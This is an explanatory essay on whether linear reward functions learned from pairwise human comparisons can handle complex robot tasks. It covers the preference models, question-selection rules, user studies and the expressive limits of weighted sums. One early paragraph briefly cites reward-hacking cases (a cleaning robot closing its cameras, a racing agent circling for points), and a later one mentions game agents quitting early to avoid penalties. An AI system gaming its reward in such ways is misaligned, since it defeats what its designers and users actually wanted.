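# Linear reward functions in active preference learning for robots, and whether they limit complex tasks

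## Learning a robot's reward from comparisons

Active preference learning is a method for finding out what a person wants a robot to do. The robot shows two pieces of behaviour and the person picks the better one. After a number of these answers, a program estimates a reward function, which gives higher scores to behaviour the person prefers. The robot then plans or trains to get a high score. The method is called "active" because the program selects each pair for how informative the answer is likely to be, whereas a passive method would show pairs at random.

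Many of these methods assume a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of a few quantities that an engineer picked in advance, such as speed or distance to the nearest person. Roboticists disagree about how complex a task a linear reward can handle. Critics hold that complex tasks need a neural network as the reward, combined with deep reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error and neural networks choose its actions. Neural network rewards have needed far more answers from people than linear ones.

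### Why comparisons

Writing a robot's reward function by hand is difficult. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, give the example of a robot that has to open a door. If the only reward comes when the door is open, the robot gets almost no signal during its early attempts. If the engineer adds partial credit for the door's angle and for closeness to the handle, the robot can learn from every step, but it may also collect that credit in ways nobody wanted. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells the familiar cases of a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its cameras, and an agent in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of AI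 systems that surprised their makers, call systems trained by reinforcement learning exceptionally prone to this. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that even experienced practitioners often arrive at their reward functions by trial and error, and that robots still exploit them.

The other obvious source is demonstration, in which a person performs the task and a program infers the reward behind it. But it is hard to steer an arm with many joints along a good path. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) gave this as their reason for turning to comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, on which many later active methods build. They added that people also struggle to put a number on how good a movement was. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention that demonstration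 is also difficult with robots whose bodies are nothing like a human's. And people do not always want what they demonstrate. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, cite driving studies in which people preferred a more timid car to one that drove as they did.

Comparing behaviours is easier for the person, who only has to recognise the better one, but it also provides less information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference learning very inefficient on its own, because it involves recovering a continuous function of many dimensions from choices between two options.

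### A cup, a person and two features

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a seven-joint robot arm carrying a cup of coffee over a table, past a laptop and a person. A simplified version of this task is enough to define the terms.

A state is the joint angles of the arm and the positions of the things around it at one moment. An action is a command to the arm. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here one complete carry from start to goal. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the clips of one to two seconds that Christiano and colleagues showed people. A feature is a number that a program computes from a state or a trajectory. Merker and colleagues use four features for the coffee task: the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Only distance to the person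 and uprightness are needed here.

Suppose trajectory A swings wide of the person but tilts the cup, while trajectory B keeps the cup nearly level and passes close. On an invented scale, A scores 3 for distance and 1 for uprightness, and B scores 1 and 2. A linear reward then has the form

R(ξ) = w₁ × distance(ξ) + w₂ × uprightness(ξ)

where ξ stands for a trajectory and the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the person cares about each feature. The program knows the features and has to learn the weights. To do so it puts a preference query to the person: A or B?

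### From rewards to answers

People make mistakes and change their minds, so the program needs a preference model, a formula for the probability of each answer given the two rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.14), or 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to estimate the chance that one player beats the other.

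The model can also be used to infer the weights from the person's answers. Suppose the program starts with four equally likely candidate pairs of weights, and the person picks A. Using Bayes' rule, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would pick A, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability distribution over possible rewards given the answers so far.

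| Weights (distance, uprightness) | R(A) | R(B) | Chance of picking A | Posterior after answer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The answer makes it more likely that the person cares about distance, but it doesn't rule out any of the four candidates. Someone who cares only about uprightness would still pick A about one time in four. Real methods do the same with continuous weights, usually by keeping a large sample of candidates instead of four.

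Without noise, picking A would tell us that R(A) is at least as large as R(B). Then 2w₁ ≥ w₂, which means distance must weigh at least half as much as uprightness. This would rule out the last row of the table entirely. Shi and Knox work in this noise-free setting, where every answer makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights and discards one side.

Some researchers use the probit model instead. Bıyık and colleagues write it as P(person picks A) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) interprets both formulas as describing a person who perceives the value of each option with a random error and picks whichever seems larger. Normally distributed errors lead to the probit formula, and errors from a Gumbel distribution, which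 is slightly lopsided, lead to Bradley-Terry. With √2σ set to 1.7, the probit model gives probabilities of 0.72 and 0.88 for reward differences of 1 and 2, close to Bradley-Terry's, so the choice of formula matters very little to the argument over linear rewards.

Both formulas predict near-certain answers when the difference is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

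### What an answer leaves open

A bit is the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for these methods, makes this point about a question asking whether a car should speed up or slow down at an intersection. At one bit each, ten perfectly reliable answers can single out one candidate from at most 1,024. Noise lowers the information gained a good deal. For the question about the cup, with the four candidates in the table, the expected gain is about 0.17 bits. Comparing two trajectories with identical features would give no information at all. Researchers have therefore proposed several rules for choosing questions well.

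A constant added to the reward can't be identified from comparisons, however many the person answers. Adding 100 to every trajectory's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so every answer is as likely as before. Bıyık and colleagues set the constant by fixing the reward at zero for one arbitrary point in feature space, and Christiano and colleagues shift the learned reward to an average of zero. The constant is harmless when the robot only chooses among complete trajectories. It can cause problems when the robot receives reward at every time step and can end the task early, because a bonus per step favours prolonging the task and a penalty per step favours ending it early. Neither can be identified from comparisons between segments of equal length. Kaufmann and colleagues mention game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards.

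Doubling both weights turns a reward difference of 1 into 2, which raises the probability of choosing the better trajectory from 0.73 to 0.88. A person who cares twice as much and a person who answers more carefully therefore produce the same data, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that separating the two requires some reference reward for calibration. The scale of the reward does not affect which trajectory is best. Shi and Knox treat only the direction of the weights as unknown, which leaves n − 1 numbers to learn for n features. For the cup, that is one number, the ratio of the distance weight to the uprightness weight.

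### Three meanings of "linear"

Linear methods in active preference learning do not assume that the reward is linear in the raw state, which for the arm would mean a weighted sum of joint angles and object coordinates. Such a reward would be useless for the cup, because no weighted sum of the angles reproduces the distance to the person, which depends on them through sines, cosines and a square root.

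These methods assume that the reward is linear in chosen features. The engineer can compute each feature, such as distance or uprightness, with any formula, including a nonlinear one, but the reward must be a weighted sum of the features. Shi and Knox trace the standard defence of this assumption to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in a 2000 paper on inferring rewards from demonstrations that the features can contain the nonlinearity. Whether a reward counts as linear therefore depends on what one takes as its inputs. For example, Christiano and colleagues describe the built-in rewards of their eight simulated robotics tasks as both linear in distances, positions and velocities and quadratic in the features.

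Statisticians use "linear" in another sense, for models that are linear in the parameters being learned. For example, with d for distance and u for uprightness, the reward w₁d + w₂d² + w₃u + w₄du is curved in d, and its last term makes the value of distance depend on how upright the cup is. Each unknown weight still only multiplies a number that the program can compute beforehand, so all the calculations above stay the same. An engineer who suspects a curve can add a squared term to the list, with one more weight to learn. A neural network is not linear even in this sense, because most of its parameters are inside nonlinear functions. The program can then no longer treat an answer as a flat cut through the space of weights.

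The dispute is whether a linear reward, a weighted sum of features that someone chose before asking the first question, can capture what people want from a robot.

### The charge against both sides

Hejna and Sadigh argue that active methods that assume the reward is linear in predefined features are "too inexpressive to scale to modern robot learning with complex objectives". Methods that combine preferences with deep reinforcement learning don't make this assumption, but Hejna and Sadigh consider them "far too feedback inefficient to be effectively used by humans". They report that recent deep methods needed thousands to tens of thousands of answers, which came from a simulated teacher, a program that answers from a known reward in place of a person. Their own method also uses a neural network, but first trains it on other tasks.

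For the first criticism, they cite the 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues, which says that linear rewards are "not sufficiently expressive". The paper replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts a probability distribution on whole functions. It still starts from features, though, and assumes for computational reasons that there are only a few. It supports its point with a small robot golf task. This is decent evidence that a weighted sum can fail on a given short list of features, but rather weak evidence for a claim about modern robot learning in general.

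Hejna and Sadigh make the same criticism in their introduction but cite Christiano and colleagues instead. Christiano and colleagues contrast their simulated robots, which have dozens of degrees of freedom, with earlier work on systems that had four, where researchers could assume a reward linear in hand-coded features. They say the added complexity forced them to use other reward models. This explains their design choice, but it does not show how a linear reward would have done on the same tasks.

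Dorsa Sadigh co-wrote the 2017 paper on active comparisons, the Gaussian process paper and the 2022 critique, so this is not a dispute between rival groups of researchers. Work published since the critique still assumes linear rewards, including papers by Merker and colleagues and by Shi and Knox, and *CRED* (2026), a method that varies the robot's environment as well as the questions.

The positions differ on three points. The first is whether any weighting of the listed features ranks the trajectories as the person does, and what to do when none does. The second is the number of answers needed, since learning a ratio of two weights takes far fewer than learning the parameters of a neural network. The third, which gets less attention, is whether the learned objective is correct. A flexible model can fit the same answers in many ways, some of them wrong for situations that no question covered,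 while a linear model may assign high confidence to the wrong weights because the list left out the feature that mattered.

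## The case for a weighted sum of chosen features

The main argument for linear rewards is that they can be learned from few answers. Most of the user studies in this section asked people 10 to 30 questions per task, and with a weighted sum the program only has to find a few weights from those answers. A linear reward also keeps the calculations simple enough for the program to choose each question based on all the earlier answers. Sadigh and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 and tried it on a simulated car. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) made the method much faster, and later work has kept most of its structure.

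### One answer, one cut

Each trajectory ξ has a list of feature values, φ(ξ), with one number per feature. If the features come from single time steps, the program adds them up over the trajectory. The reward is

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

where w is the list of weights and the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding the results. The Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards, which for trajectories A and B is

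R(A) − R(B) = w · ψ, with ψ = φ(A) − φ(B)

In the coffee example, ψ = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), so w · ψ = 2w₁ − w₂.

Because w and 2w rank all trajectories the same way, Bıyık and Sadigh only consider weight vectors of length at most 1. With two features, the candidates fill a disc of radius 1, and with ten, they fill a ten-dimensional ball. Before the first answer, the program treats all points in the ball as equally likely.

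A question then cuts the ball along w · ψ = 0, which for the cup is the line 2w₁ = w₂. Trajectory A has the higher reward on one side of this line and B on the other. Because people make mistakes, the program only makes a soft cut, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(answer | w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−I w·ψ))

Here I is +1 if the person picks A and −1 if the person picks B. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each w by the formula's value for that w, as it did for the four candidates in the coffee example.

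Because the weight vector w has length at most 1, the product w · ψ can never exceed the length of ψ. If two trajectories are 1 apart in feature space, the model therefore never gives either answer a probability above 0.73, whatever the weights. This means the units of the features affect the reliability the model assigns to the person's answers. Palan and colleagues avoid this by including a separate parameter for the person's reliability.

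### Why the calculations stay easy

After a few answers, no simple formula describes the posterior, so the program represents it with a sample of weight vectors, 1,000 of them in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments. It draws the sample with a Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the ball. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small move. It always accepts a move to a more probable point, and it accepts a move to a less probable one with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities, so it accepts a move to a point half as probable half the time. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

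A random walk like this may explore only one peak of a distribution that has several. A linear reward avoids this problem because it guarantees a posterior with a single peak, which a neural network does not. The logarithm of the soft cut is a concave function of w, meaning that it never curves upwards, because w enters the formula only through w · ψ. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so the logarithm of the posterior stays concave however many questions the person answers. Fast sampling methods exist for such distributions, which are called log-concave.

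For speed, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the soft cut with the simpler min(1, e^(I w·ψ)), which is also log-concave. It leaves weights that agree with the answer unchanged and shrinks the others more the further they are from the line. The approximation is fairly crude near the line. At w · ψ = −1 it gives 0.37 instead of 0.27, and at zero 1 instead of 0.5.

The other computational advantage is that a single sampled w can score any trajectory with one dot product, given the trajectory's features. Bıyık and Sadigh generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, computed ψ for each pair once, and used the same list for every question in every experiment. Computing the predicted answer to each of the 500,000 possible questions under each of the 1,000 sampled weight vectors takes 500 million dot products, but each involves only a few numbers. When a new answer comes in, the program updates the sample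 of weights without recomputing the features.

### Choosing the question by volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that is expected to remove the most volume, where volume means the total probability left after the soft cut and before rescaling. If the person picks A, a weight vector w loses a share 1 − P(A | w) of its probability. Averaging over the sample gives the volume that the answer "A" would remove, and the same calculation works for "B". The program looks for the pair of trajectories that gives

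max over A, B of min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it uses the inner minimum to score each question by the answer that would remove less.

For the coffee task, the four equally likely candidates had chances of picking A of 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which average 0.60. The answer "A" would therefore remove 0.40 of the volume and "B" would remove 0.60. The question's score is the smaller amount, 0.40. The two amounts always add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 0.5. A question reaches it when both answers are equally likely, averaged over all the candidates.

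In the original method, the program generates each question from scratch instead of picking from a list of recorded trajectories. It searches over the starting state, the movements of other agents in the scene, and two sequences of actions for the robot, with the constraint that the trajectories obey the robot's dynamics. This can produce situations that rarely come up in recorded driving, but each search is slow and may stop at a pair of trajectories that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall.

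The procedure is greedy, so it picks the best next question without planning further ahead. A program could do better by planning a whole sequence, with each question depending on the earlier answers, but Sadigh and colleagues prove a limit on the improvement. If the best possible strategy removes a certain volume in k questions, greedy selection removes at least a share 1 − ε of that volume in k × ln(1/ε) questions. For a share of 95%, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so 30 greedy questions remove at least 95% as much volume as 10 perfectly planned ones. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes less volume the more the program has already learned.

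This guarantee ignores several errors that occur in every real run, which Bıyık and Sadigh list for their version of the theorem. The program uses finite samples of possible trajectories and weights, it uses a simplified formula for the soft cut, and its search may miss the best question. The theorem also assumes that the person answers as the preference model predicts. It only compares the greedy program with the best strategy available on the same robot, and that strategy may not be very good if the robot can't produce informative pairs. The theorem is a good reason to skip long-range planning, but it doesn't predict how many questions a robot will need to ask.

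### How many answers the weights need

Suppose there are two features, the person makes no mistakes, and the robot can always find a pair that splits the remaining candidates in half. Only the direction of w matters, so the candidates form a circle. Each answer halves what remains, leaving an arc of 360/2^k degrees after k answers. This is about 11 degrees after five answers and 1.4 degrees after eight, which is more precision than most tasks could use.

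With ten features, the direction of the weight vector w has nine unknown numbers. Learning each to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 means choosing among ten values for each number, or a billion combinations in all. Each answer gives at most one bit, so the program needs at least 9 × log₂(10), or about 30, answers. This is a rough minimum, because people make mistakes and questions rarely split the remaining candidates exactly in half.

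By the same estimate, each extra feature, such as a squared term for distance, requires only a little over three more answers. Being able to add features this easily is probably the best reply to the complaint that weighted sums are too rigid, at least when the engineer can guess what is missing. The next section covers cases where no weighting of the chosen features works.

### Questions that people can't answer

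Volume removal can give the highest possible score to a useless question. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, ψ is zero, and every candidate w gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Either answer then removes exactly half the volume, so the question scores higher than the coffee question, which scored 0.40. But the robot learns nothing about w from the answer, because every candidate's probability is halved.

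In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a question made of identical trajectories is always among the best by volume removal, however many options the robot shows. They conclude that volume removal had worked in earlier studies only because the search was imperfect and tended to stop at other, more useful questions. The greedy guarantee does not solve this problem because it covers only the volume removed, and a pair of identical trajectories removes a lot of volume.

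Questions with nearly identical options cause the same trouble. In an example from the same paper, a household robot must learn how fast to move when reaching for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely to be right. Splitting the range in half leads the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could see. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, asking about 2 and 8 metres per second would also split the range at 5, and most people could answer easily.

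Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w. For a question Q with answer q, they write it as

information gain = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | w, Q)]

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the program. The second is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the person's weights, so it measures how hard the person finds the question. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

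Suppose half of the sampled weight vectors give A a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. The average probability is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Each weight vector's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the second term is 0.29 bits and the expected information gain is 0.71 bits. If all the sampled weight vectors give A a probability of 0.5, both terms are 1 bit and the expected gain is zero. Volume removal gives both questions its maximum score of 0.5.

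Switching to information gain requires computation of the same order, because the program uses the same samples of w and the same predicted probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues also prove a similar greedy guarantee for information instead of volume, assuming a finite set of possible questions and no sampling errors.

They add an "About Equal" button for people who can't decide. In their model, δ is the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. With δ = 1, a person comparing two trajectories with equal rewards presses "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. If one trajectory's reward is higher by 2, the person picks it 73% of the time, presses "About Equal" 22% of the time and picks the other 5% of the time. With the button available, a pair of identical trajectories is no longer the best question, even under volume removal.

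Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. The engineer assigns each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, and the program subtracts it from the expected gain. The program should stop once the result is negative for even the best remaining question, because with diminishing returns no later question can make up for the loss. The main difficulty in practice is deciding how many bits of information justify a minute of someone's time.

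### Tests in simulation

To test these methods, researchers usually pick a "true" weight vector, have a simulated teacher answer according to it, and measure how close the learned weights come, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine starts near 0, before any answers are given, and reaches 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

The driving task of Sadigh and colleagues uses five features rather than raw coordinates: staying on the road, staying in the lane, speed, heading, and distance to the other car. The road and lane features, for example, are bell-shaped functions of distance, so the penalty falls off quickly as the car moves away from the edge. The active method learned the weights faster than both a method that did not optimise its questions and one that picked them from a fixed set.

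Bıyık and Sadigh used more varied tasks and also recorded how long each question took to compute.

| Task | Features | One question at a time | In batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | distance to lane, speed, heading, distance to other car | 79 s | 5.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | final angle, final distance to pad, total rotation, path length, final vertical speed, flight time | 177 s | 4.1 s |
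| Driving a car up a hill | furthest point in each direction, time to reach the flag | 96 s | 3.8 s |
| Swimming | horizontal and vertical displacement, total distance | 189 s | 4.1 s |
| Tossing a ball | range, height, rotation, distance to nearest basket | 149 s | 3.9 s |

Few people would wait three minutes for each question, so Bıyık and Sadigh choose ten questions at once. The ten most uncertain questions would often be near-copies, so their best method starts with the 200 most uncertain, finds the two with the most similar ψ, and discards the less uncertain of the two. It repeats this until ten are left. But the program can't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth question, so in principle it needs more questions overall. In the spacecraft and ball tasks, however, the batch methods learned better than the original method, probably because the original's search got stuck on poor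 questions. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison of times isn't entirely fair, because the batch methods chose from pairs generated in advance.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on driving, ball tossing, a reaching task for a robot arm, and an abstract test system. With 100 simulated people, each with random weights, learning was faster with information gain on all four. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes, choosing the worse trajectory 2.8 to 3.5 times per run on average, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. Most of the improvement came in the early questions, where a wrong answer harms learning most.

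In all of these simulations, the true reward was a weighted sum of the features on the program's list. The results show how quickly a program can find the weights when the linear assumption holds, but not how often it holds for real people, so the user studies matter more to the dispute.

### Tests with people

Sadigh and colleagues asked each participant in their driving study only 10 questions, starting from a reference distribution over the weights instead of a blank one. Participants then rated driving based on the learned weights and on altered versions of them, and tended to prefer the learned weights. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, possibly because the set of features was limited and the simulator was simple, so the study gives little evidence that the method can capture individual taste.

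Bıyık and Sadigh found larger differences among ten people who answered 150 questions for the driving and ball-tossing tasks. Most wanted a similar driving style, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another saw some of the collisions as near misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. In the tossing task, four weights were enough to distinguish three groups. Some people wanted the ball in the green basket, some wanted it in the red one, and a third group preferred green so strongly that they would rather see the ball thrown far away than into the red basket, because a long throw at least looked like an attempt at green.

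About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving when the speed was fixed and only the steering was optimised, and about 100 were enough for tossing. By the estimate above, four features need at least 10 answers. People's mistakes and the use of batches probably explain much of the difference. One patient person could still give 100 answers.

For *Asking Easy Questions*, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot, which has wheels and a seven-joint arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which were which. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. This is good evidence for information gain over volume removal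 after 15 answers. The study didn't measure whether people were satisfied with either behaviour, or whether a nonlinear reward would have suited them better.

### Starting from demonstrations

Much of the effort in these methods goes into finding the right region of the ball, and the last adjustments are quick. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, therefore begins with a demonstration. The person steers the robot through the task once, and the program multiplies the probability of each w by e^(β w·φ(demo)). This favours weights under which the demonstration scores well, and a larger β gives the demonstration more influence. The exponent is linear in w, so the posterior still has a single peak. The program then chooses questions by volume removal, as before.

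In simulated tasks with three or four features, one demonstration and 10 questions did as well as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. For the arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because the arm demonstrations were of lower quality and led the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a real Fetch robot to reach for a goal while keeping its hand low and avoiding a block. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and a standard method, with five demonstrations and no questions. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref and said they would rather use DemPref again. The standard method often put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the robot than it had been in training,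 the arm sometimes didn't reach for the goal at all.

Training took about 30 minutes per person, and several participants complained that the program needed about 45 seconds for each question. They did not rate DemPref as easier to use than the other method.

After learning the weights, Palan and colleagues trained the robot's movements in simulation with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. A linear reward can therefore be combined with deep reinforcement learning. The weighted sum defines the goal, a neural network learns how to move, and the person's answers are needed only to learn the weights.

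### The assumption in current use

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues, 2026) still uses a linear reward, information gain and a start from demonstrations. It addresses the problem that DemPref had with the arm. People who demonstrate a task can't pay attention to everything at once. Someone steering a cup of coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget about the person at the table. A program that assumes the demonstrations show everything the demonstrator cares about will infer that distance to the person doesn't matter, and it will waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

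The method sorts the features into those that are well demonstrated, those that are relevant but neglected, and those that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table. It detects the neglected features from how much they vary across the demonstrations. To find the irrelevant ones, it asks a language model about each feature ten times and takes the majority answer.

It then summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution over the weights, and edits that distribution for each group of features. It keeps the estimates for the well-demonstrated features, erases those for the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. Merker and colleagues call the result an informed prior. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so maximising information gain automatically produces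 questions about them. The robot can also display an explanation with each question, such as a request to focus on distance to the laptop.

All of this depends on each named feature having its own weight. A neural reward model that takes raw states as input has no single parameter for distance to the person, so there would be nothing comparable to erase or to name in an explanation. Supporters of linear rewards could emphasize this advantage more than they usually do.

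Merker and colleagues tested the method on the coffee task and on a similar one in which the arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. They measured the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest, and compared it with the result from a program that used the same demonstrations and information gain but no corrections. The informed prior raised the reward by up to 30.8%, in the best of 20 configurations after four questions. The average gain over all the configurations, 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, is a better guide to what a user could expect.

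In simulation, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward later declined. A person who attends only to the laptop gives the program no information about how to balance it against everything else.

In the user study, 12 people answered 10 questions for each of two versions of the coffee task, with and without the informed prior and the explanations. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants did not clearly prefer having them, though, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest. The study made things easier for the method in two ways. The program was given the correct grouping of features instead of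 having to work it out, and participants followed four stated objectives instead of their own preferences.

Merker and colleagues also ran some of the learned behaviour on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat (represented by a box in the simulated room). With demonstrations that neglected the cat, the uncorrected program still carried the knife much closer to it after 10 questions than the program with the informed prior did. The result for the stove was less clear because its feature measures distance to the centre of the cooktop, so a path can pass close to the stove's edge and still score well, however accurate the weights are.

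## What a weighted sum of features cannot express

Accurate weights don't help if no weighting of the listed features matches what the person wants. Suppose the household robot that reaches for a plate can move at any speed v from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the person wants it to move at 5. If speed is the only feature, the reward is w × v, and no value of w makes 5 the single best speed. A positive w makes 10 the best, a negative w makes 0 the best, and with w = 0 all speeds tie.

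Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. If a person picks a speed of 5 over a speed of 2, that is evidence that w, the weight on speed, is positive. If they also pick 5 over 8, that is equally strong evidence that w is negative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the weight that best explains both answers is zero, which would mean the person doesn't care about speed, even though it is the only thing they care about.

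### Why the best behaviour is at the edge

The same problem occurs with any number of features. Each trajectory the robot can perform is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The convex hull of these points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If a trajectory's point is strictly inside the hull, no weights make that trajectory the best, except all-zero weights, which make every trajectory tie.

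The proof is short. Call the point p and the weights w. Because p is inside the hull, we can take a small step from p in the direction of w and still be inside. If the step has length ε, the new point q scores

w · q = w · p + ε|w|

which is more than p scores. The robot may have no trajectory at q. But every point in the hull is a weighted average of points that the robot can reach, and the score of q is the same average of their scores. An average can't be higher than all the numbers that go into it. At least one reachable trajectory therefore scores as much as q or more, and so beats p.

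A weighted sum of features rules out many sensible compromises. Suppose a robot has four ways to get past a person, and an engineer scores each from 0 to 10 for clearance and for quickness.

| Route | Clearance | Quickness |
|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 10 | 0 |
| Straight past the person | 0 | 10 |
| Through a gap between two tables | 4 | 4 |
| Slowly and close to the person | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants a bit of both might choose the gap. With positive weights w₁ and w₂, the gap scores 4(w₁ + w₂). The detour and the straight route average 5(w₁ + w₂), so at least one of them always outscores the gap. Negative weights don't help, because another route still outscores it.

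Researchers who plan robot paths with several objectives call a route like the gap Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route improves on one feature without doing worse on another. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) notes that research on human-robot interaction commonly models preferences as weighted sums, and shows that these miss some of the best trade-offs even in simple planning problems. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) gives an example of an indoor robot that can't find a path between obstacles under any weights.

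Both papers replace the sum with a maximum. For the four routes, the planner would multiply each route's shortfall from 10 on each feature by that feature's weight, then score the route by the larger result. With equal weights of 1, the gap scores 6 and every other route scores 10, so the planner would choose the gap, which has the lowest score. This rule can find every Pareto-optimal route, but it takes more computation. In preference learning it would also lose a major advantage of linear rewards, because the difference between two rewards would no longer be a product w · ψ, and the posterior could have several peaks.

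*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal choices when the policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. A robot that tossed a coin between the detour and the straight route would average 5 on both features, which beats the gap. But on any given day the person would get either a long wait or a close pass.

Weighted sums also can't express that how much one feature is worth depends on another. Suppose going fast is good when nobody is near and bad when somebody is. Let v be 1 for fast and 0 for slow, and let n be 1 if somebody is near and 0 if not. The reward is w₁v + w₂n, so going fast always adds w₁, whether or not anybody is near. If w₁ is positive, the robot will go fast even near people, and if w₁ is negative, it will go slowly even when nobody is near.

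### Mini-golf with two features

The small golf task behind Hejna and Sadigh's criticism tests this limit with people. In a 2020 paper on Gaussian processes, Bıyık and colleagues had a Fetch robot hit a ball towards eight targets. They fixed some of the arm's joints so that only the speed and angle of the shot could vary, and used those two numbers as the features. Ten people, aged 19 to 28, each gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot was given neither the scores nor the targets' locations.

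A linear reward on speed and angle can only favour shots that are harder or softer and further to the left or right. The shot with the highest reward is therefore always near a corner of the range of possible shots, and the reward can never favour a target in the middle.

Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order. Fifteen, chosen by information gain, trained a Gaussian process, which can represent curved rewards. Another 15, chosen the same way, trained a linear reward, and 15 random questions trained a second Gaussian process. The remaining five, also random, tested how well each learned reward predicted the person's answers. The robot then played the best shot according to each reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

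| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions did significantly better than the other two methods on both measures. But there were only 50 test answers in total, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.62 is six answers.

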